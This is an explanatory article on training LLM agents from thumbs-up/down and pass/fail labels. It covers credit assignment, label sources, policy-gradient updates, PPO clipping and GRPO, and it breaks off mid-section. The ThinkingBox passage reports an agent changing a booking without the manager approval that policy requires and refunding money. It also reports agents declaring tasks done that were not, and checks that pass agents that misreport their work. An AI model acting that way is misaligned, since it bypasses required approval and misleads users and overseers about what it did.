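# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for training LLM agents, and why it does not show where an error lies

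## LLM agents, approval labels and reinforcement learning

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, running commands or talking to a user. Developers can improve an agent by collecting verdicts on its work, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a pass or fail from an automatic test, and using them to change the model through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries things out and adjusts based on the scores it receives.

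A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a binary label, meaning only good or bad, though some systems add a neutral 0 for "no verdict". An agent may have written thousands of tokens before the user clicks, and the label applies to all of them. A thumbs-down therefore does not show which of the agent's actions went wrong, and the simplest training methods adjust the probabilities of all the actions in the same direction.

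### A bug fix in ten steps

Agents work in a loop. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software agent chooses an action, executes it through a tool such as a command line or a file editor, and observes the result, which informs the next action. A step is one action together with the tokens that express it, including the line or two of reasoning that many agents write before they act. In conversation, a step is usually called a turn. A run is the full sequence of steps and observations from request to result, which papers usually call a trajectory or episode.

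In a hypothetical run, the owner of a small online shop gives a coding agent a bug report about a sales report that omits orders from the last day of the month.

| Step | What the agent does | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the bug report | Orders from 31 March are missing from the March sales report |
| 2 | Searches the code for the sales report | One match, the file `sales.py` |
| 3 | Opens `sales.py` | The report counts orders dated before the month's end date |
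| 4 | Writes and runs a short script to reproduce the bug | A test order from 31 March does not appear |
| 5 | Opens `dates.py`, which supplies the end date | The end date is the last day of the month |
| 6 | Edits `dates.py` so that the end date becomes the first day of the next month | The editor saves the file |
| 7 | Runs the script from step 4 again | The order now appears |
| 8 | Runs the tests for the sales report | All pass |
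| 9 | Adds a test for orders on the last day of a month | The new test passes |
| 10 | Tells the user that the report is fixed | The user finds orders from 1 April on the March invoices and clicks thumbs-down |

The mistake is in step 6, where the agent moved the end date. The shop's invoices use the same date and count orders dated on or before it, so moving it made them wrong. Changing "before" to "on or before" in `sales.py` would have fixed the report without affecting the invoices. Step 8 can also be criticized, because the agent ran only the sales tests, and a test of the invoices would have exposed the damage. The other eight steps were sensible.

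The order of events is realistic. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that their agent mostly alternated between editing and running code from the fifth turn onwards, and that submissions peaked at around turn 10. The faults are also realistic. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, list several bad habits in the runs of three agents, including writing successive fixes without testing between them and stopping before a proper test has confirmed the fix. They also describe a mismatch similar to step 8, in which the agent's reasoning calls for the relevant tests, but the agent runs unrelated ones and takes their success as proof. Mismatches between reasoning and action were rare, but a single one could make a run fail.

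Ten steps is short by current standards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### What a label covers and what it contains

The shop owner's thumbs-down is an outcome-level label, which rates the result of a whole run. Step-level labels rate each step separately, so this run would need ten, with step 6 marked "bad" and perhaps step 8 as well.

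Automatic tests usually produce outcome-level labels too. Ayyad and colleagues explain that a fix counts on SWE-bench only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. If the shop's test suite had covered the invoices, the agent's work would have failed under that rule, in agreement with the owner's verdict. An agent that repeated one command until its time ran out would have failed too. Runs with the same outcome can fail in very different ways, so Ayyad and colleagues look at the steps as well as the results when they choose which tasks to test an agent on.

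For chatbots, the distinction between labelling a result and labelling a step hardly matters. In the older form of training, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, an episode consists of one prompt and one response. The response is the only step, so a label on the result is also a label on the step. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses data of this form, with each thumbs-up or thumbs-down attached to one prompt and its one answer. For agents, Zhang, Geng and colleagues define a reward that can include both kinds of label. The agent receives one reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for steps that bring it closer, and zero for every other step. If the developer has only the owner's click, there are no intermediate rewards, so the first nine steps of the run receive zero and step 10 receives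 −1.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluative feedback, which expresses how good an action was, from directive feedback, which expresses what to change. Their system, *OpenClaw-RL*, trains agents on the reactions to their actions. A user who writes "thanks, looks good" gives only evaluative feedback, as does a passing test. The comment "You should have checked the file first" contains both kinds. An error message that points to a particular line can also supply a correction, with no human involved.

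This second distinction is independent of the first. A "bad" rating on step 6 would locate the shop's error exactly but give no hint of how to fix it. A comment on the finished result, such as "March invoices have to stop at 31 March", describes what is wrong but leaves the agent to find the step. The thumbs-down neither locates the error nor describes it. Like all purely evaluative feedback, it also concerns only what the agent did, so it contains nothing about the edit to `sales.py` that the agent never tried. A learner with no other source of information has to find better actions by trying them.

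### From a label to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given the request and everything in the run so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities.

The reward is the number that scores the result, say +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Most methods first subtract a baseline, which is the reward expected in that situation. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. If the agent earns a thumbs-up on seven out of ten requests of this kind, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A thumbs-up then has an advantage of +0.6 and a thumbs-down has one of −1.4, so a single thumbs-down, the rarer result, changes the model more than a single thumbs-up.

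The basic policy-gradient rule raises the log-probability of what the agent wrote in proportion to the advantage. In the notation of Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the advantage $A_t$ as the score, it reads

$$
\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)
$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Training moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The logarithm is used partly because it turns the probability of a long text, which is a product of its tokens' probabilities, into a sum with one term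 per token.

The rule goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named this class of algorithms REINFORCE. Williams also gave a version for tasks in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode. Applied to the shop run, with reward $r$, baseline $b$ and a learning rate $\alpha$ that sets the size of the adjustment, it is

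$$
\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_{t=1}^{10} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)
$$

The same number multiplies all ten steps in the sum, so opening the right file in step 3 gets the same −1.4 as the bad edit in step 6. The sum includes only what the agent wrote. It leaves out file contents and test output because, as Lambert's derivation shows, the probability of the environment's response does not depend on the model's weights.

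Williams proved that the average update lies in a direction that increases the expected reward. The agent opens the right file in good and bad runs alike, so over many runs the updates push that action's probability both up and down. An edit like the one in step 6 occurs mostly in runs that fail, so its probability falls on balance. But the proof applies only to the average, and any single update may push most of a run the wrong way.

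Without a baseline, training would strongly reinforce nearly everything done by an agent that succeeds on most requests. Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline makes updates vary less and, Lambert notes, leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The baseline's effect averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to one. Updates still vary considerably when rewards are sparse and take only two values. Methods differ in how they estimate the baseline; GRPO, for instance, averages the rewards of several runs on the same task.

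### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions in a run were responsible for its result. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the problem under that name in 1961, in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". His example was a program that plays chess or checkers. It makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses, and Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

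Minsky considered dividing the credit for a win equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this could work where the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, but that systems with such independent decisions were weak problem-solvers. In the shop run, some decisions depended on earlier ones, and the tests in step 8 were too narrow only because of what the agent had changed in step 6. Minsky also quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Both wanted to break the task into subgoals and reward the program for reaching them.

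Minsky gives the cautionary example of a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and used each success to reinforce the individual instructions. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because the method rewarded instructions one at a time, although a program works because of a group of instructions that function together.

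Splitting credit equally has worked better in later results than Minsky and Newell expected. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write out long chains of reasoning from rewards that marked its answers to mathematical problems as correct or incorrect, with the same advantage for every token of an answer. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter runs but becomes less informative as runs grow, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In a survey, Zhang counts 56 methods since January 2024 whose main purpose is to distribute credit better, 31 of which deal wholly or partly with agents.

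### Why developers use binary labels anyway

Giving a binary label takes very little expertise. Minsky had already remarked that the trainer of a learning machine need not know how to solve the problem and only has to detect success or failure. Even if the shop owner can't read code, they can still recognise a wrong invoice. To label step 6, they would need to know that two parts of the shop's software share a date.

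Binary labels are also easier to get than comparisons, the other common form of human feedback, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Users of a product normally see one answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) call binary labels "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect than preferences" and designed KTO, a method for training on them, in the hope that volume could make up for a weaker signal. Their results seem to support this. When they split existing comparisons into separate good and bad answers, KTO did as well as or better than DPO, a standard method that uses the pairs intact. That result does not necessarily carry over to agents, because it concerns labels on answers rather than on long runs.

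Evaluative feedback is also easier to get than corrections or step-level labels. Some users of a product will react to it, and a developer who can run a test gets a pass or a fail for a little computing time. Wang and colleagues' system obtains an evaluative score from every turn that it judges, but only some turns draw a reaction that contains a usable correction. Step-level labels from people are the hardest to get. To mark each step in the SWE-bench runs that Zhang cites, a person would have to read 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, about as much text as a novel.

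## Where thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from

A developer can get binary labels by asking users to click, watching what users do, having a language model read the reactions to each step, or checking the finished work with a program. The last column of the table matters most for locating an error, because a label can narrow the search only to the stretch of work it covers.

| Source | What the developer records | Who or what decides | What the label covers |
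|---|---|---|---|
| Button | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user | One reply, or all the work behind it |
| Behaviour | Keeping, undoing or asking again | A rule that the developer wrote | The suggestion or reply that the user reacted to |
| Judge model | The user's next message or a tool's output | A language model | The step just before the reaction |
| Automatic check | The files or database at the end | A program | The whole run |

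### Button clicks

Feedback buttons are now common in consumer products. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 had a feedback tool. Thumbs were the most common format, often followed by a list of reasons to tick and a box for comments. Users mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives the researchers tried, and one user said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

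A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show which quality the user was judging. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the top comment in some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while the top answer on a mathematics site tends to be the most correct. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether people were voting for humor or correctness. Similarly, a thumbs-down on an agent's work could mean that the result was wrong, slow to arrive or badly explained.

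The people who click are also not a random sample of users. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail, and a few mobile versions accepted only complaints. They also interviewed 13 eBay users, asked each to imagine that an AI feature had gone wrong, and watched them try to report it. Users who imagined an unhelpful answer readily chose the thumbs, but some who imagined a harmful answer or a technical fault looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. A log of thumbs-downs may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

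Labels can overstate dissatisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to click than satisfied ones. Published click rates are hard to find, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives nine thumbs-ups and five thumbs-downs, so 36% of the labels are negative, although only 10% of users were dissatisfied.

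This distortion does little harm to a comparison between two ways of doing a task, because it divides the odds of a thumbs-up by five for both, and the better one still has the higher odds. Selection does more harm when one group of users clicks more than another and wants something different, because training then favours the group that clicks more. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores for language models hid the preferences of minority groups.

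### Which work a click applies to

Most of the tools that Frik and colleagues inspected collected feedback on a single text reply, and few collected it on a whole chat. Even so, their participants disagreed about what they were rating. When a feature produced one item, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others thought they referred to the whole feature. When an answer combined generated text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs covered only the listings and others thought they covered everything. The eBay staff who evaluated the designs thought that separate buttons for each part could also confuse people and would take more effort.

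In an ordinary chat, a thumbs-down on one reply at least shows which turn was bad, but not which part of it. If a reply has nine correct sentences and one with a wrong price, the single thumbs-down applies to all ten.

With an agent, it can be unclear even which turn a label refers to, because the user may see only one message after many steps of work. The shop owner in the earlier example saw the message from step 10, but the faulty edit was in step 6. If the developer attaches the thumbs-down to the message alone, training penalizes the agent for its report and not for the edit. If the developer attaches it to the whole run, the label covers the edit but also the eight sensible steps.

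### Keeping, undoing and asking again

Labels can also come from how users react to an agent's work. Users keep or delete a suggested line of code, accept or undo an edit, and move on or ask the same question again. A developer needs a log of these reactions and a rule for converting them into labels. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL, the system that learns from reactions to an agent's actions, uses a repeated request, a rejected answer or a change of direction as evidence about the previous reply. These labels can come from people who would never click a thumb, which reduces the selection problem.

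They are also easier to misread. A user who asks again may have left out a detail the first time, and one who changes direction may have finished the previous task. Users may also reject an answer for reasons unrelated to any error. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a language model played a student who didn't want homework to look as if an AI had written it. The simulated student asked for a revision whenever the answer had features such as bold text or numbered lists, even if the mathematics was right. A simulated teaching assistant in the same experiments considered any grading response under 100 tokens insufficient.

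A weakness of acceptance as a label is that a user may keep an edit before noticing a problem with it. If the shop owner had checked only the sales report on the first day and opened the invoices a week later, the first day's log would have shown the edit as kept.

### A judge model that reads the reaction

A simple rule can recognise an undone edit, but it can't interpret a sarcastic reply or a page of test output. OpenClaw-RL gives that work to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's steps. The procedure has four parts:

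1. The server that runs the agent's model sorts the incoming requests. The agent's main replies and tool calls can become training data. Side work, such as organizing the agent's memory, can't.
2. The next main request in the same session contains the reaction to the agent's last step, either a reply from the user or the output of a tool. The server pairs the step with this reaction.
3. The judge model reads the pair several times, and each time it votes +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral.
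4. The majority vote becomes the label for that step, and the training method applies it to every token in the step.

The judging runs separately from the agent, so users don't wait for it and the developer can use a larger judge or more votes. If a user reads the last reply and leaves without sending another message, there is no reaction to judge.

Each label covers one step, which is much more specific than a verdict on a whole run. But the judge rates the step by what happens right after it. In the shop run, the editor saved the file after step 6, the missing order appeared after step 7 and the tests passed after step 8. A judge would probably vote 0 or +1 on all three. The owner complained after step 10, so the only −1 among the ten labels would go to the agent's closing message instead of the step with the error.

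The judge may also misread the reaction. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who had a language model turn written feedback into yes-or-no labels such as "code readability: no". Three volunteers each checked 126 of these labels against the original text, and their majority verdict matched the model's label in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The feedback was also easier to interpret than most chat replies, because it came in paragraphs of 50 to 250 words rather than short remarks like "hm, ok".

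*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for business agents. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, checked whether simulated customers had made unsupported claims. On a sample of 120 messages, they matched the human reference 77% and 80% of the time, and nearly all their errors were false alarms. Two human reviewers agreed with the models' joint procedure on all 60 messages it had passed, but on only 32 and 30 of the 60 it had flagged. Judging whether a customer invented a fact is a different task from judging whether an agent's step was good, so the percentages don't transfer directly. But a judge of agent steps that erred in the same way would penalize many acceptable steps.

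Repeated voting helps if the votes' errors are independent. If five independent votes are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But votes by one model on the same message are unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous reply can mislead the model every time. Even different models can share mistakes. In Li and colleagues' full audit of 19,390 messages, the two judges agreed on 97% before any discussion, and 1,092 of their 1,227 flags came from that initial agreement. Human reviewers still rejected close to half of the flags they sampled.

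### Automatic checks of the final state

If a developer can specify what the finished work should look like, a program can do the labelling. ThinkingBox does this for 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. Each task has a starting database, a set of tools, a company policy and a customer or employee whom a language model plays. When the agent has finished, a program compares the database with the expected one. Li and colleagues write the verdict on a run as a product of $m$ checks:

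$$
V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}
$$

A single failed check makes the product zero, whether the agent entered a wrong value, left out a record or changed something it should have left alone. The agent may take any route to the right result. The verdict covers the whole run, which averaged about 12 tool calls for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B.

Such a check can give a very different result from the customer's rating. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), an article on a Microsoft site for developers, describes a traveller who asks to swap a suite for a deluxe room on a $1,450 booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. The traveller might well have clicked thumbs-up, but the run failed the check. The article also describes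 the reverse problem, in which an agent confirmed a request for a quiet room but left the special-requests field in the booking empty, which the traveller would discover at check-in.

These cases are typical of how agents fail on the benchmark. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the run ended cleanly, with the agent declaring the work finished and asking no question in its final message. In 67%, the agent had also changed some data and the last tool output contained no explicit error. A developer who labelled runs by how they ended would have marked most of these failures as successes.

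Checks of the final state are sometimes wrong too. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the program ignores what the agent told the user, so an agent that updates the right records but misreports what it did still passes. The benchmark also accepts only one final state per task, and Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes, though such tasks are common in real work. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies database queries, where two queries can return the same results but mean different things. For instance, a search for customers in France and a search for customers in Paris return the same list if every customer in France lives in Paris.

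Technical faults also produce wrong labels. If a server crashes during a run, a "fail" label doesn't reflect anything the agent did. Li and colleagues counted system errors as failures in their benchmark results, while Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that reports them separately. Reporting them separately is better for training.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B with the pass-or-fail verdict as its only reward. Before training, they ran the model on a pool of candidate tasks and kept 187 that it was likely to pass sometimes but not always. None of these tasks were in the benchmark. Each of the 50 training steps used 18 tasks with eight runs per task, so the updates used about 7,200 binary labels.

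| On the 507 benchmark tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |

The success rates come from Li and colleagues, and Kundu and Milletari confirm the rise from 38 to 107. The trained model also left the traveller's booking untouched in all 20 attempts. The last row comes from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Training made the agent much more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time, but didn't widen the range of tasks it could do at all. According to PyTorchKR, the project's code page describes the benchmark as new tasks from the same kinds of work as the training tasks, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would do on other kinds.

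### How wrong labels weaken the signal

A simple model shows what occasional mistakes cost. Suppose that a good result gets a "bad" label with probability $a$, and a bad result gets a "good" label with probability $b$, whatever the agent did to produce it. Let $r$ be the correct label, +1 or −1, and $\tilde r$ the one that the developer records. On average,

$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (b - a) + (1 - a - b)\,r
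$$

The term $b - a$ is the same for every run, so subtracting a baseline during training removes it and leaves the correct label multiplied by $1 - a - b$. If 20% of good results and 20% of bad results are mislabeled, the average difference between the labels of good and bad results shrinks to 60% of what it would be with correct labels.

For example, suppose one way of fixing a bug works in 70% of runs and another works in 50%. With correct labels, their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. If 20% of labels are wrong, the better fix gets a thumbs-up in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of runs and the other still gets one in 50%, so the gap shrinks to 12 points. Individual labels vary about as much as before, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many to detect the smaller gap, because the number required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

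| Share of labels that are wrong | Remaining signal | Labels needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 40% | 6× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

Moderate random error therefore weakens the signal but does not remove it. If every disagreement in Wang, Zeng and colleagues' check was a model error, and the model erred equally often on "yes" and "no", an error rate of 11% would leave 78% of the signal. But if runs were labelled by whether they end cleanly, $b$ would be about 0.85 on Li and colleagues' figures, which would leave at most 15% of the signal even if every successful run were labelled correctly.

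When negative labels are rare, the overall error rate can be low even if many of them are wrong. The judges in Li and colleagues' audit flagged 6% of messages. If half of those flags were false, only about 3% of all labels would be wrong, but half of the negative labels would be. The 3% error rate would understate the effect on training, because the rarer label changes the model more.

All of this assumes that labeling mistakes are equally likely whatever the agent did. If users tend to approve of one particular kind of error, the wrong labels consistently reward that error, and collecting more labels reinforces it.

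## How a good-or-bad label changes the model's weights

Training software turns a label into an advantage by a method that depends mainly on whether the developer has one response to a request or several. A user's click labels a single response, while an automatic test can grade as many attempts as the developer will pay for.

### One response, one label

The shop owner won't file the same bug report eight times and rate eight fixes. With one response per request there is no group to average over, so Wang and colleagues set the advantage in OpenClaw-RL equal to the label:

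$$
A_t = r, \qquad r \in \{-1, 0, +1\}
$$

Every token of the response gets the same value from the label. If the judge model labels a 200-token step "bad", all 200 tokens get −1, including those of a correct file name. A neutral step gets 0, which would make its update zero, so the system keeps the step only if the reaction to it also contained a usable correction. Training starts once 16 samples have accumulated, and the server then switches to the new weights.

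This crude rule can work. In the simulated homework tests, a small model that learned only from these labels needed an average of 21.1 sessions to meet its user's preference three times in a row, or 14.1 when three users shared the model. An earlier test on the project page of Wang and colleagues showed only a slight improvement. The preferences in these tests were mostly about style, which runs through a whole response, so a uniform update can change it more easily than it can correct one bad edit among ten steps.

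### A limit on each update

Training software often makes several small adjustments from one batch of labels. After the first, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and further adjustments can overshoot. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a way to limit this, known as PPO, which both OpenClaw-RL and GRPO use. It starts from the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the agent wrote it:

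$$
\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{now}}}{p_t^{\text{then}}}
$$

Here $t$ counts tokens rather than steps. The ratio starts at 1, and a ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. Training then maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$
\min\big(A_t\,\rho_t,\; A_t\,\rho_t^{\text{clip}}\big)
$$

Here $\rho_t^{\text{clip}}$ is the ratio after clipping, which keeps it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by setting any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$ in their experiments with general agents, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.28.

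With a thumbs-up, $A_t = +1$ and the expression becomes $\min(\rho_t, 1.28)$. It increases with the ratio up to 1.28 and is constant beyond that, so the token's gradient is zero there. With a thumbs-down, $A_t = -1$ and the expression becomes $-\max(\rho_t, 0.8)$. It increases as the token's probability falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8, and is constant below that.

| Probability when the agent wrote the token | A thumbs-up stops pushing at | A thumbs-down stops pushing at |
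|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.28% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | No limit, since 1.28 × 90% exceeds 100% | 72% |

The minimum in the formula matters when a token's ratio has moved the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens have lowered an approved token's ratio to 0.7. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so training pushes the ratio back up. Schulman and colleagues explain that clipping ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

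Clipping only loosely limits how far a token's probability can move. Once a token reaches its limit, clipping stops that token's feedback from pushing it further, but all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can still carry another past its limit. The limits also reset with each batch, so five batches that each push a token down to its limit would leave it with 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its original probability. At the first adjustment, when every ratio is 1, the clipped objective gives the same update as the plain policy-gradient rule.

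Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with symmetric limits of 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so we can learn little about LLMs from the scores themselves.

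The higher upper limit was added later. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, use the same pair of limits and list the higher upper limit among methods that preserve variety in the policy's output. With an upper limit of 1.2, a useful token with a 1% probability could rise to only 1.2% in one batch.

OpenClaw-RL also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, typically the model before training. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

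### What goes missing without a baseline

Setting $A = r$ leaves out the baseline, which makes individual updates noisier. Suppose the agent uses two methods equally often to fix a kind of bug. One works 90% of the time and the other 70%, so with labels of +1 and −1 their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.4.

With no baseline, training reinforces both fixes. The agent comes to favor the better one in the long run only because that fix typically gets a larger push per use. In a batch of 16, chance can reverse this. If the agent uses the worse fix 11 times and the better one 5 times, the typical pushes add up to 11 × 0.4 = 4.4 for the worse fix and 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 for the better one, so training shifts the agent toward the worse fix. The agent uses the worse fix at least 11 times in about one batch in ten.

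Subtracting the overall average of 0.6 turns the typical pushes into +0.2 and −0.2. The worse fix then tends to become less likely, no matter how often the agent uses it.

Xu and Ding tested the effect of the baseline by removing it from their own method. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on mathematical problems that it could solve with a Python interpreter, and its results dropped severely without the baseline. This version still subtracted the average of the whole batch, so a single average over all tasks doesn't seem to be enough, presumably because a failure on an easy problem then counts the same as a failure on a very hard one. With a separate baseline for each problem, the variance of the advantages was nearly 50% lower than that of the raw rewards.

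### Several attempts at the same task

If a program can check the result, the developer can run the same task many times and compare the attempts. GRPO does this with a group of, for example, eight attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what this means for a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a share $p$ of the attempts pass, the average reward is $p$. The variance is

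$$
p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)
$$

so the advantage of an attempt with reward $r$ is

$$
A = \frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}
$$

Putting in $r = 1$ and $r = 0$ gives

$$
A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}
$$

If two of eight attempts pass, $p$ is 0.25. Each pass gets an advantage of $\sqrt{0.75/0.25} = +1.73$, and each fail gets $-\sqrt{0.25/0.75} = -0.58$. Labels of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

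| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer result again gets the larger advantage, whether it is a success on a hard task or a failure on an easy one.

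*Goldilocks RL* (2026) contains a derivation of how large the whole update is. If $S(o)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $o$, the size of the average update is

$$
\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[S(o) \mid \text{pass}] - \mathbb{E}[S(o) \mid \text{fail}]\, \big\rVert
$$

The part on the right measures how much the passing attempts differ from the failing ones. Whatever the two groups share cancels on average, so GRPO trains the model on the differences between attempts. The factor on the left is largest when half the attempts pass.

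Mroueh also calculated how far such training can go in the ideal case, where each round finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If $p_0$ is the success rate of the original model and $p_{n-1}$ the rate after the previous round, the new odds of success are approximately

$$
\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)
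$$

If the original model passes a task 25% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the exponential is about 10. One round then changes the odds of success from 1:3 to about 10:3, a success rate of 77%. With further rounds, the rate settles at about 81%. Wang and colleagues use a much weaker penalty of 0.01, which would put the ideal limit close to 100%. Real training falls short of the ideal, but Mroueh proved that the limit is always higher than the starting rate.

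The proof requires the original model to succeed sometimes, because if $p_0$ is zero, multiplying the odds leaves them at zero. This is consistent with the ThinkingBox training run, which did not increase the number of tasks the agent could pass at least once. The ideal update also multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so a direct fix and a fix with unnecessary steps keep their relative frequency if both pass.

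### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, each reward equals the average and each advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, even if one attempt was one character away from a correct fix and another deleted the wrong file. Software that implements GRPO adds a small number under the square root to avoid dividing zero by zero.

For a group of $G$ attempts with success probability $p$, the chance that all of them end the same way is

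$$
p^G + (1-p)^G
$$

If all eight attempts in a group get the same label, the group gives no training signal. The chance of this is less than 1% for a task the agent passes half the time, 43% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at 99%. Groups without a signal therefore become more common as the agent's success rate rises above 50%. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of attempts in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%.

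One remedy is to keep running a task until it has produced at least one pass and one fail. Xu and Ding give the expected number of attempts as

$$
\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1
$$

This comes to 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%. Zhang cites 131,000 tokens per run for SWE-bench, so 100 attempts would take about 13 million tokens.

It usually takes less compute to choose tasks with mixed results beforehand, as Li and colleagues did for ThinkingBox. But this excludes the hardest tasks from training, where the agent most needs to improve.

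### A running average instead of a group

A developer can also remember how the agent did on earlier attempts. Xu and Ding's method keeps one number $\hat v$ for each task, an estimate of the agent's current success rate. After an attempt with reward $r$, the software computes

$$
A = r - \hat v_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - \hat v_{\text{old}})
$$

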